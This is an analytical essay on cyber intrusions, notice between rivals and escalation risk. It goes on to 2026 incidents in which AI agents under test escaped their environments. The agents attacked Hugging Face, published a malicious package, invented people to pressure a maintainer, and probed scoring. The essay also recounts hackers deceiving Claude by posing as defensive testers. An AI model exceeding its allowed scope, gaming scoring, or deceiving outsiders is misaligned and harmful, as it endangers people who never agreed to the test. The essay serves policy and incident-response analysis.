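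His example comes from the 2000s, when Chinese hackers kept getting into American networks. The NSA responded by breaking into five of the computers the hackers worked from. It found the source code of their new tools and information about their future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. The agency could then block attacks it would otherwise have discovered too late. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan said this was great from an American point of view, but wondered what the Chinese would have thought if they had found the intruders.

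In *Roundtable 10-6*, a set of reviews of Buchanan's book, Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018) break his argument into three parts. A serious intrusion can take years to prepare, so a state that might want to attack during a war has to get in during peacetime. Defenders also have reasons to break in, as the NSA did. And anyone who gets in, for whatever reason, could later use the same access to cause damage. Buchanan points out that a country couldn't station troops in its neighbor's territory and call this defense, because everyone would see it as an invasion. Governments tolerate spying much more readily, so they are more willing to send hackers than soldiers.

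Militaries call the groundwork for a future cyberattack "operational preparation of the environment". In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) examined how Chinese and American leaders think about this groundwork and how their hackers operate. They found that the groundwork is difficult to distinguish from spying, and concluded that nobody can dismiss the risk that it will cause unintended escalation in a crisis between the two countries. Their caution seems about right, since such escalation hasn't happened yet.

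Notice wouldn't have helped the NSA much. If it had told Beijing about the intrusion, the hackers would have moved to other computers. Even if they had stayed, a promise that the access was only for defense would have described only its purpose at the time. The NSA would still have had the access a year later, when someone in Washington might have wanted to use it for something else.

### Satellites that watch for two kinds of missile

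A misunderstanding would be most dangerous if the intrusion affected the systems behind nuclear weapons. Acton (2018) points out in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* that some of these systems also serve conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for a nuclear attack but also help to shoot down conventional missiles.

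Suppose Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and American defenses keep stopping them. Russia might attack the American warning system just to get its missiles through, but Washington could think Russia was preparing for a limited nuclear strike. In 2018, the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to an attack on such systems. Acton thinks a nuclear threat, or a conventional strike deep inside Russia, would be more likely than nuclear use.

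The same mistake could happen in reverse. If the United States damaged a Chinese radar that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, Beijing might fear for its nuclear weapons and scatter its mobile missiles to protect them. Washington might then mistake this for preparation to fire them.

A later article by Acton, *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), describes three ways hacking could lead a state to believe wrongly that its nuclear forces were under attack. The state could mistake spying for an attack. Malicious software meant for a conventional network could accidentally spread to a nuclear one. Or the state could blame the wrong country, especially one with which it was already in a crisis. In February 1998, the United States found hackers in its military networks while it was preparing to bomb Iraq. Officials assumed that Baghdad was responsible, but the hackers were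 teenagers, some of them American.

Notice can help only with the first of these mistakes. Nobody can give notice of an accident, and the teenagers wouldn't have used an official channel between Washington and Baghdad even if one had existed.

Even when the intruder is only spying, an honest notice that the rival believes may do little to prevent alarm. Acton argues that a state could be certain an intruder only wanted to collect data and still be frightened, because data on where its mobile missiles are would help an enemy destroy them. A state normally can't tell whether its camouflage is fooling a satellite, but finding an intruder in its command network proves that some of its defenses have failed.

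Acton also supports a promise between rivals not to hack each other's nuclear systems, and thinks the fear of being caught and hacked in return could enforce it. As a smaller first step, he suggests that governments assure each other that only a head of state or government can approve such an operation. A rival would then learn how these decisions are made without learning about any particular operation. But the assurance might backfire, since a rival that discovered an intrusion would assume that the other country's leader had approved it.

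### When the probed system is an AI

Acton defines spying as collecting data without damaging the system, and an attack as interfering with the data or with people's ability to use it. Adversarial testing of a live AI fits the second definition better, even if the tester only wants to learn. Suppose an AI helps radar crews tell missiles from birds, and a rival feeds it false signals to see which ones it gets wrong. The AI's mistakes will appear on the crews' screens. With a day's notice, the crews would know not to panic, but they would also have a reason to ignore a real missile that arrived during the test, so no sensible government would accept this arrangement.

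The rival could instead steal a copy of the AI and test it on its own computers, where the owner would not see the tests. But an owner who discovers the theft will know that the rival can practice until it finds a false signal that works every time, which makes a stolen model much more worrying than a stolen report about it.

It is also hard for the owner to check whether an intruder has changed anything. Engineers can find and delete malicious software on a computer, but if somebody has put a backdoor in an AI's training data, there may be no such program to find. It is then almost impossible to confirm quickly a message saying "we only looked". The owner may switch the AI off, which during a crisis could leave the owner's commanders with worse information when they are most nervous.

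People may also react to doubts about an AI by ignoring it. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise on the use of AI in nuclear command, in which players trusted advice from people more than from machines. Such distrust would give some protection against a false alarm caused by a probe, but it might also lead leaders not to act on a real one. The study lists both paralysis and escalation among the dangers of poisoned data. Its findings come from one exercise, and it suggests that the distrust may fade as AI becomes more familiar.

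If software reacts to a probe before any officer sees it, the notice has to reach the software too. CNAS warned in a 2021 report that faster combat could push militaries to hand more decisions to machines, which can't interpret a vague order, such as to stand firm without starting a war, the way a good officer would. Newer AI models handle vague instructions much better than those of 2021, but the software on a drone may be far simpler than a chatbot. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews, and an official could just as easily forget to update a drone's software.

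### How much a notice should reassure anyone

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on honesty. Suppose a country finds 1,000 intrusions in its AI systems over several years, of which 200 are attacks and 800 are tests. Before any message arrives, an intrusion is 20% likely to be an attack.

Now suppose testers announce 90% of their tests, and attackers falsely announce some of their attacks as tests. The table compares two cases, one where attackers do this for 10% of their attacks and one where they do it for 60%.

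| | Attackers announce 10% | Attackers announce 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Announced tests | 720 | 720 |
| Announced attacks | 20 | 120 |
| Chance that an announced intrusion is an attack | about 3% | about 14% |
| Unannounced tests | 80 | 80 |
| Unannounced attacks | 180 | 80 |
| Chance that an unannounced intrusion is an attack | about 69% | 50% |

The 3% comes from dividing the 20 announced attacks by all 740 announced intrusions. When attackers rarely send false notices, a notice cuts the chance that an intrusion is an attack from 20% to 3%. When they usually send them, it cuts the chance only to 14%, which may not reassure a nervous general enough to stop him. If attackers sent notices as often as testers do, the chance would stay at 20%.

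A notice rule also makes an unannounced intrusion more alarming. Without the rule, an unexplained intrusion was 20% likely to be an attack. With the rule and mostly honest notices, an unannounced one is 69% likely to be an attack. The 80 tests that nobody announced, perhaps because an official forgot or one agency didn't know what another was doing, now look like probable attacks. A government that promises notice and then keeps a few tests secret may therefore cause the alarm it wanted to prevent.

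In a crisis, the country might initially think any intrusion was 50% likely to be an attack. If attackers announced 10% of their intrusions and testers announced 90% of theirs, an announced intrusion would be 10% likely to be an attack, and an unannounced one 90% likely.

These figures leave out spies, who never announce themselves. Suppose 400 of the 800 harmless intrusions are spying and the other 400 are tests. If notices are mostly honest, an announced intrusion is about 5% likely to be an attack and an unannounced one about 29%. An unannounced intrusion is only a little more alarming than any intrusion would be without the rule, because most unannounced intruders are spies. This case is probably closer to relations between the United States and China. Notice could reassure each side about the other's announced tests, but most of the intrusions each finds in its networks would remain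 unexplained.

Attackers will also send false notices more often if notices reassure people more, because they gain more from each one. Requiring notices to give exact addresses and hours would make lying harder, but it would let the target block honest tests.

### War games about hacking nuclear command

The danger of misreading also depends on how frightened leaders behave. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied this with a war game that 580 people played in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020. The players included naval officers, diplomats, nuclear specialists, technologists and students. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose neighbor had stirred up an uprising in a border region. Ninety-seven teams played a second scenario, in which the neighbor had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

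The researchers randomly gave some teams a hack that could disable the neighbor's nuclear command. They told other teams that the neighbor could do this to them. Some teams had both the hack and the weakness, and some had neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|
| A hack but no weakness | 41% | 21% |
| A hack and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
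| A weakness but no hack | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams with only a weakness used nuclear weapons, though they should have been the quickest to do so if fear of being hacked made leaders strike first. Many of their players (60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second) thought the weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. The teams that could hack the neighbor took more risks, and many combined the hack with plans to destroy the neighbor's nuclear weapons by other means.

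The percentages for nuclear use represent only about eight teams, so the exact figures don't mean much. The researchers also made the hack unusually powerful to see whether even an extreme one would matter.

Some teams with a weakness responded by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons without asking, or by planning to have machines launch them. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate if anybody successfully attacked the command system, even if there had been no nuclear strike. Under orders like that, a commander who misread a test as an attack could start a nuclear war without any decision by the country's leaders.

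The game doesn't test notice directly. The players learned about the weakness from a briefing and never had to work out why an intruder was in their network. Each team wrote one plan per scenario and had no live opponent. The hack in the game also stopped a country from launching weapons, whereas a probe of a warning AI might make it report missiles that don't exist. The most relevant result for AI is probably that teams were willing to automate a launch when they didn't trust their networks. The game also suggests that the prober's confidence can be as dangerous as the target's fear, and notifying the target doesn't address that confidence.

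In the reviews of Buchanan's book, Jon Lindsay describes an earlier series of war games in which American officials and officers avoided cyberattacks early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative. Later they preferred bombs and missiles, which they thought would work better. If real leaders behave this way, they may leave a rival's AI alone during a crisis, but the important intrusions may have begun years earlier.

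### Surveys and real incidents

In survey experiments, researchers ask people how their country should respond to an imaginary attack and randomly vary one detail between respondents. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in 2019 that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television-style news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks. Cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation only when they killed people.

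A probe that kills nobody would therefore probably not lead to public demands for war. But voters usually don't hear about an intrusion into a military AI until long after their government has responded. Officials also know more than survey respondents about what the intruder could do next. These surveys are most relevant to a public incident, such as a test that causes a blackout, and have little bearing on a false warning inside a command center.

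Real incidents are consistent with the surveys. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found cyber conflict between only 20 pairs, most of it mild. According to Schneider and colleagues, research using case studies, experiments and war games has found little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. The Cato Institute also found that cyber operations had not led to escalation, but warned that more aggressive American policies could change this.

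There are occasional exceptions. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

Lindsay thinks hacking may even reduce escalation, because it gives rivals a way to compete without shooting. A state that discovers a deep intrusion might learn that it would lose a war and decide to make concessions. He accepts that a misunderstanding could lead to war, but points out that none has. (Buchanan's book opens with an American spy plane that strayed over the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis. It didn't start a war either.)

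Nina Kollars offers another reason why a government may be reluctant to retaliate. So many criminals, contractors and hobbyists break into networks that it often can't be sure who is responsible. Notice would remove some of this doubt. If Washington told Beijing that it was about to probe a Chinese system, Chinese leaders could no longer blame criminals, and might feel they had to respond to avoid looking weak.

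This evidence applies poorly to a probe of nuclear warning systems during a war. The records mostly cover peacetime spying and vandalism and include few identified probes of military AI, and researchers have no large collection of attacks on nuclear command to study. For an ordinary intrusion, the risk of war seems low enough that notice would mainly save both sides an expensive investigation and some angry exchanges. Notice could matter much more in the rare case that Acton describes, but no past cases show whether it would work.

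### How close Able Archer 83 came to disaster

In November 1983, NATO headquarters staff practiced escalating from a conventional war in Europe to the use of nuclear weapons, in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with Moscow were very bad. Soviet pilots had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. NATO held the exercise every year, but this one included some new procedures for sending messages.

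American intelligence later learned that the Soviet Union had put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, decided not to recommend a matching response. If NATO had raised its own alert, each side could have taken the other's precautions as proof that an attack was coming.

Officials and historians still disagree about how dangerous this was. A 1984 US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders hadn't feared an imminent war. A 1990 review for the president, declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never believed NATO was about to attack, and that later accounts exaggerated the scare.

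Soviet intelligence watched these exercises every autumn, so it had a good idea of what was coming even without a formal announcement. If Miles is right, this familiarity may have kept everyone fairly calm. But if the 1990 review is right, knowing that NATO had scheduled an exercise wasn't enough to reassure Soviet officers, who thought a real attack might begin under cover of one.

### Exercises and tests as a pretext

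The Soviet officers had good reason to worry about this. In October 1973, Egypt prepared to cross the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise. Israel had become used to such exercises because many earlier ones had ended quietly. Each honest notice makes the next one easier to believe, so a state that plans to lie once can spend years building trust first.

In February 2022, Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise near Ukraine's northern border. They said it would end on February 20, and Belarus's foreign minister promised that the Russian soldiers would then leave. Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia what its forces were doing, and Russia didn't answer. The exercise continued past February 20, and on February 24 Russian troops invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarus.

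Western governments weren't fooled, because satellites showed field hospitals, supplies of blood and far more troops than an exercise would need. A company that finds an announced tester in its AI system has no comparable way to check that the tester is only running a test.

A false claim of testing can also deceive the AI model used in an attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were doing defensive tests. They also split the work into small tasks that looked innocent individually. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that the hackers got into a small number of the targets. China denied involvement.

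Claiming to be security testers helped the hackers because real testers make the same requests. Claude had no contract to read and nobody at the target to phone. A human tester who doubted a client could have asked the target's security chief whether the company had agreed to the test. Before a model attacks a live network, AI developers could similarly check the customer's identity and confirm directly with the system's owner that it has agreed to the test. The developer would have to find the owner's contact details itself, since a hacker could supply a false phone number.

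A power-grid operator that receives an email announcing a test has a similar problem. Deconfliction works only if the operator's contact knew about the test before the activity began.

### Bulk queries that can look like research

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

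Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had complained about similar campaigns in April. The agencies accept that distillation itself is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

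The campaigns used fraudulent accounts, resellers that removed customer information, and prompts that got a model to reveal the reasoning behind its answers, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the American developers hold most of the logs.

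The companies reportedly hid their identities and didn't claim to be researchers, but their queries could easily resemble research. In February, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had made 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an honest study of a chatbot's refusals could easily exceed. Security Arsenal, a security vendor with an interest in the problem, says that individual distillation queries often can't be distinguished from research. A developer has to look for connections between accounts, such as shared payment details or identical prompts sent minutes apart.

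The agencies suggest that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. An honest researcher who tests a chatbot through an anonymous account could be mistaken for a distiller, spend months studying answers that no ordinary customer would receive, and publish the wrong conclusion.

Notice would protect the researcher here if the developer believed it. But a distiller could also claim to be studying safety, so the developer would need a way to check, such as confirmation from a university. A researcher who wants to know how the chatbot treats ordinary users might still prefer to stay anonymous. She could run a few of the same prompts through friends' accounts and see whether the answers differ.

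### Sealed notices

A tester who can't reveal a plan beforehand could give a sealed notice using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The common SHA-256 function produces a 64-character fingerprint for text of any length. Changing a comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

The tester writes down the test's target, dates, methods and limits, and adds a long random number to the text. Without this number, a rival could guess likely plans, calculate their fingerprints and see whether one matched. The tester then publishes the text's fingerprint or deposits it with a neutral organization, which records the date. If the target raises the alarm, the tester hands over the plan and the random number. The target then calculates the fingerprint itself and checks that it matches the original.

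The neutral organization never sees the plan, so it can't leak the tester's secrets. This improves on giving a friendly government a description in an envelope. A match proves that somebody had written this exact plan by the deposit date, so the tester can't have invented the test after getting caught.

A sealed plan doesn't prove that the tester meant no harm. A state preparing to sabotage a rival's AI could deposit a plan for a harmless test, then use the same access for sabotage. If caught early, it would open the plan and apologize. It could also deposit a hundred plans and open only the one that best fitted what the target had found. Since sealing a false plan takes almost no effort, attackers might do it as often as testers. In the worked example, an intrusion with a sealed plan would then still be 20% likely to be an attack.

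A public register could make the second trick harder. It would number each state's deposits and require the state to open all of them after, say, two years. A state with ninety-nine unused plans would be expected to explain them. But the rule would also force honest testers to reveal old probes, including any weaknesses the rival hadn't fixed, and intelligence agencies would strongly oppose it.

A sealed notice also has no effect until someone opens it. An officer who finds an intruder in a warning system needs an answer within minutes, and the people with the plan may need hours to get permission to release it. A sealed notice is better suited to less urgent disputes.

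Private testers could use sealed notices more easily than states. A researcher accused of theft could show that she had written down the purpose and limits of her test a week earlier. A careful thief could do the same, but most thieves probably wouldn't bother. For every risky test, an AI company could automatically deposit a fingerprint of the setup, including the intended target and network access. If an agent escaped the test environment and broke into a hospital, the company could show investigators that the written target had been a practice network. Investigators would still need the logs to check whether the company had run the test it described.

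## When a test reaches people who never agreed to it

A sealed plan doesn't help a hospital that an escaped agent has broken into. Such accidents became fairly common in 2026. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents doing something unauthorized in training or testing, and about half of them reached an outsider, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The article's writer, an executive at the security company Mitiga, thinks the real number is over 80. That is one person's tally, and Mitiga sells security, but even the lower figure means about fifteen cases involved people who hadn't agreed to a test.

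### Whom the agents reached

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave them a benchmark called ExploitGym in an isolated research environment, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, according to Paubox's *ai safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026). The models got onto the internet, identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark, and attacked it from July 11 to 13. METR (August 2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions, and the agents also touched four accounts at four other services.

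Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had accidentally reached real organizations. The testers had wanted the models to solve practice exercises and had told them that they were in an offline simulation. But the machines were connected to the internet, which TechRadar attributes to a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator. One model published a malicious package in a public registry, where programmers get ready-made code, and the package ran on 15 systems, including one that belonged to a security vendor.

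*Incident Report* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test meant to compare a new cyber range with an older one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to find, for example, a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. It deliberately gave the agents access to the internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations.

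In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent strangers messages and files meant to get them to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Still, the maintainer had to deal with an experiment without knowing about it, much as the Linux maintainers did in 2020, though this time no researcher had planned it.

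Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, so nine in 43 isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

TechRadar briefly mentions several other cases. OpenAI's agents reached the website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Google's Gemini breached three companies in May, and one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police. TechRadar also lists the US State Department's online forms among the systems affected. Meta is one of the four companies that disclosed incidents, but TechRadar doesn't name anyone Meta's agents affected.

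### How long the victims waited

| Case | When it happened | When the tester learned of it | When the tester told the affected party | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Late July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic and three organizations | From April | By July 30 | No exact date | Anthropic, in at least two cases |
| AISI's test | July 25–28 | July 28 | By August 4, in GitHub's case | AISI's security team saw the traffic, and a maintainer caught the bad code |
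| OpenAI and Medicare | June 18 | August | September 10 | OpenAI |
| Google and three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear, though Google confirmed the breach about four months later | Unclear |
| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | July 18 | About September 28 | Unclear | Apparently Anthropic |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, and the dates for Anthropic's three organizations come from Anadolu Agency (July 2026). The delays in the last three rows come from TechRadar.

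OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. OpenAI discovered the incident in August, so it took between 44 and 74 days to find out and then between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia. Better monitoring could have helped OpenAI discover the incident sooner, but it wouldn't have shortened the delay between discovery and notice.

Evidence can be lost during these delays. TechRadar says organizations typically keep logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Australian investigators would have had six days to save their logs. If the companies that Gemini breached in May learned of the breach only when Google confirmed it, their logs could have been gone for a month.

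A victim may not notice anything in the meantime. Two of the organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected its models before Anthropic told them. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, but for several days it had no way of knowing that the intruder came from another company's test.

### Duties that don't require a known target

OpenAI couldn't have warned Australia or asked for its consent on June 17, because it had no plan to test Medicare. A tester could try to list everyone an agent might reach, but if the test includes internet access, the list would cover almost everyone online.

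The tester knows enough beforehand to prepare for an accident without knowing who the victim will be. It knows when the test will run, from which addresses, and whether the agents are supposed to have internet access. It also knows that agents sometimes act outside the test's intended limits.

Containment would have helped most. But OpenAI and Anthropic both thought their test environments were closed, so a promise to isolate a test offers little protection unless somebody checks the isolation before each run. Testers should also be careful about what they tell the agent, because an agent that has been told it's offline has some reason to treat a real company's website as part of the exercise.

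AISI's agents had internet access, but, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, nobody had explicitly told them what they weren't allowed to do with it. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. Clearer instructions would have taken little effort, though some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

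Live monitoring could have ended the incident sooner. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm, but the incident had begun three days earlier, on July 25. The alarm came from AISI's general security monitoring because nobody had set up live monitoring for this test. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that relying on "detection alone after the fact" won't be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). An agent can send many messages in an hour, so the monitoring software probably needs to be able to cut the connection before anyone has read the alert.

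Once an agent has reached a stranger, the tester must find the right person to tell, which can be hard. In 2026 Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian found cloud keys belonging to CISA in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that nine emails went unanswered. He tried a contractor and a CISA reporting site meant for other organizations' flaws. CISA found out on May 15, when a reporter asked about the keys.

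In July CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to put contact details in a standard file on their website, called security.txt, and to keep reports of flaws separate from customer support. They said suppliers should ideally acknowledge a report within two or three business days. That is reasonable for a flaw in a program but far too slow when an agent is still inside somebody's network, so AI laboratories also need a phone number that someone answers at night.

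A company under attack could use the same number to ask whether the intrusion is part of a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. If Hugging Face had sent the times and addresses to every large laboratory, OpenAI might have found the match in its logs sooner. A control team does the same deconfliction in a surprise test, but here the victim has to ask several companies, and none of them knows the answer in advance. A laboratory with poor logs might also wrongly say that it wasn't responsible.

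When a laboratory finds that its agent has been in someone's network, it will usually want to finish investigating before it tells the network's owner. Waiting can spare the owner a false alarm, but the owner has half the evidence and may still have the agent's software on its machines. An early message only has to give the times, the addresses, anything the agent is known to have left behind, and a number to call. The owner may well mistake the email for a scam, so the laboratory could ask the national cyber agency to pass it on.

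Before giving an agent internet access, testers could also warn cloud providers, package registries, code-hosting sites such as GitHub, and other operators of large networks and platforms. These operators couldn't read a separate notice for each run, given that Anthropic alone had more than 141,000 runs to review. A laboratory could instead register its testing addresses and an emergency number, which operators would look up only when somebody complained.

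A register of test addresses might save several hours in the case of the power-grid operator's intrusion detector. The night shift would report the strange traffic to the cloud provider it came from. The provider would find the address in the register and call the laboratory running the test, which could stop the agent. The register would have to be confidential, because an intruder could avoid suspicion by using an address that everyone assumes is a test. The register wouldn't help if the agent acted from an unregistered address.

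Some operators would object to hosting such tests. GitHub confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. If AISI had asked GitHub beforehand, AISI might have had to redesign the test, which would have been better for the maintainer.

### What Britain, the United States and Australia tell testers to do

In an October 1 security update, AISI described more layers of network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test design, and acknowledged that no single layer is enough, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The changes follow the lessons AISI drew in August, when it concluded that its teams would have to justify internet access, previously the default for this kind of test, and assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task.

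None of those August lessons was about telling outsiders, though AISI had done this fairly well. It briefed Britain's cyber centre and other authorities on the day it discovered the incident, according to Pinsent Masons. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with, and contacted other affected parties. It said it would ask METR for an independent review. A written rule with a deadline would make it easier to expect the same of the next tester.

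The US government has gone further on disclosure. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents, often with safeguards reduced.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI, or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI) as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on their task. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident differs from an ordinary cyberattack because it originates with the AI system, which may well attack someone else's computers.

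After an incident, the operator should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't its final target. That would include the four other services in the Hugging Face case. The operator should also share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' incident responders, which would help a victim much more than an apology alone. Operators should meet any legal duty to report and are invited to send further details to NIST and the NSA. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they should also inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

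On a literal reading of "uninstructed", an attack on an outsider might not count as a control incident if the model was following its instructions. This was arguably the case in OpenAI's test with Irregular, when the model attacked a real website that had the same name as the test's invented target. The agencies also treat an action as instructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it with a hidden prompt. The website's owner would want to be told in either case. It would be simpler to require notice whenever a test reaches an outsider, whatever the reason.

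It's also unclear whether the practice of giving notice covers people who have been lied to. The maintainer in the British case and the police in Philadelphia received false messages, but nobody has said that an agent broke into their systems. The agencies count unauthorized communication with outsiders as a control incident, and they could easily say that the recipients should be told too.

TechRadar complains more broadly that the practices guide laboratories but offer little to organizations that an agent might hit. It advises those organizations to make themselves easy to find, keep logs longer, and store them where an agent can't alter them. The advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to people who had no part in the test.

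Australia published *Securing AI testing environments* on November 12, about two months after it learned of the Medicare incident. The guidance tells testers to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, give it only limited permissions, use passwords or keys that expire quickly, and practice shutting down a test in an emergency. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which fits what happened at AISI. Its four main actions don't include telling outsiders. It also covers planning for incidents, where a duty to call the victim would naturally belong.

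| | Keeping the agent in | Telling outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| UK, August and October | Justified internet access, isolation, live monitoring | AISI told those affected, but didn't list this among its lessons |
| US, October 16 | Strict lists of permitted connections, monitoring, shutdown | Notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts |
| Australia, November 12 | Limited permissions, short-lived passwords or keys, shutdown drills | Not among the four main actions |

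None of this would necessarily prevent another 84-day delay. The October practices carry no penalty, although a US laboratory that waited that long could face trouble under other reporting laws. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. That would be much faster, but a report to the government helps a bystander only if somebody passes it on. The incident channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up could relay reports when the victim is in the other country, once it has staff and rules.

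### Contracts and near misses

Companies can settle some of this in their contracts with evaluators. SC Media recommends that when someone finds a fault in a test environment, customers have the right to ask which of their past tests used it. The evaluator would report the affected runs and dates, which safeguard failed, whether the agent had contacted outside networks, and what evidence is still unexamined. Irregular has said that the incidents its customers disclosed all came from the same fault in one test scenario, so a single discovery can matter to several laboratories.

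These clauses protect the customer. The owner of a website that an agent attacked by mistake has no contract with anyone involved, and a confidentiality clause might discourage the evaluator from calling the owner. A better contract would specify who has to call an affected outsider and within how many hours, and state that confidentiality doesn't prevent the call. Otherwise, the laboratory and the evaluator could each assume the other had called.

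More than 400 people from government, business and universities discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May. The workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST plans to update its general incident response guide and may add a part on malfunctions and unintended actions, MeriTalk reports in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It also plans to look at how organizations share information about AI incidents.

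Eurasia Review proposes a short standard report for near misses as well as harmful incidents. It would state what task and tools the agent had, what it did beyond the task, how anyone found out, how outsiders were affected, and under what conditions testing resumed. The writer would have to separate what the agent did from guesses about what it intended. An agent's own explanation wouldn't count as proof, because it could be wrong or made up.

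If a laboratory had circulated a report like these in May 2026 about an invented company name that matched a real one, others could have checked their own tests before July. But laboratories have reasons to keep quiet, since a near miss is embarrassing and may interest a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer. Pilots in the US can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which doesn't fine anyone. AI laboratories might report more if they had a similar organization to report to.

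Even if reports are confidential, the people involved would have to be told. If a maintainer almost approved malicious code, the report might go to a confidential database, but the maintainer should still hear about it because the same invented accounts may contact them again. Small research groups may find the paperwork expensive. Eurasia Review suggests common templates and shared testing facilities, which would probably help these groups more with containment than with the reports.

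### Live internet or a sealed test

AISI had a good reason to leave internet access open, since a human attacker would look things up and download tools, and an agent that can't do this may seem less dangerous than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that fails to complete an attack may only have lacked the right tool.

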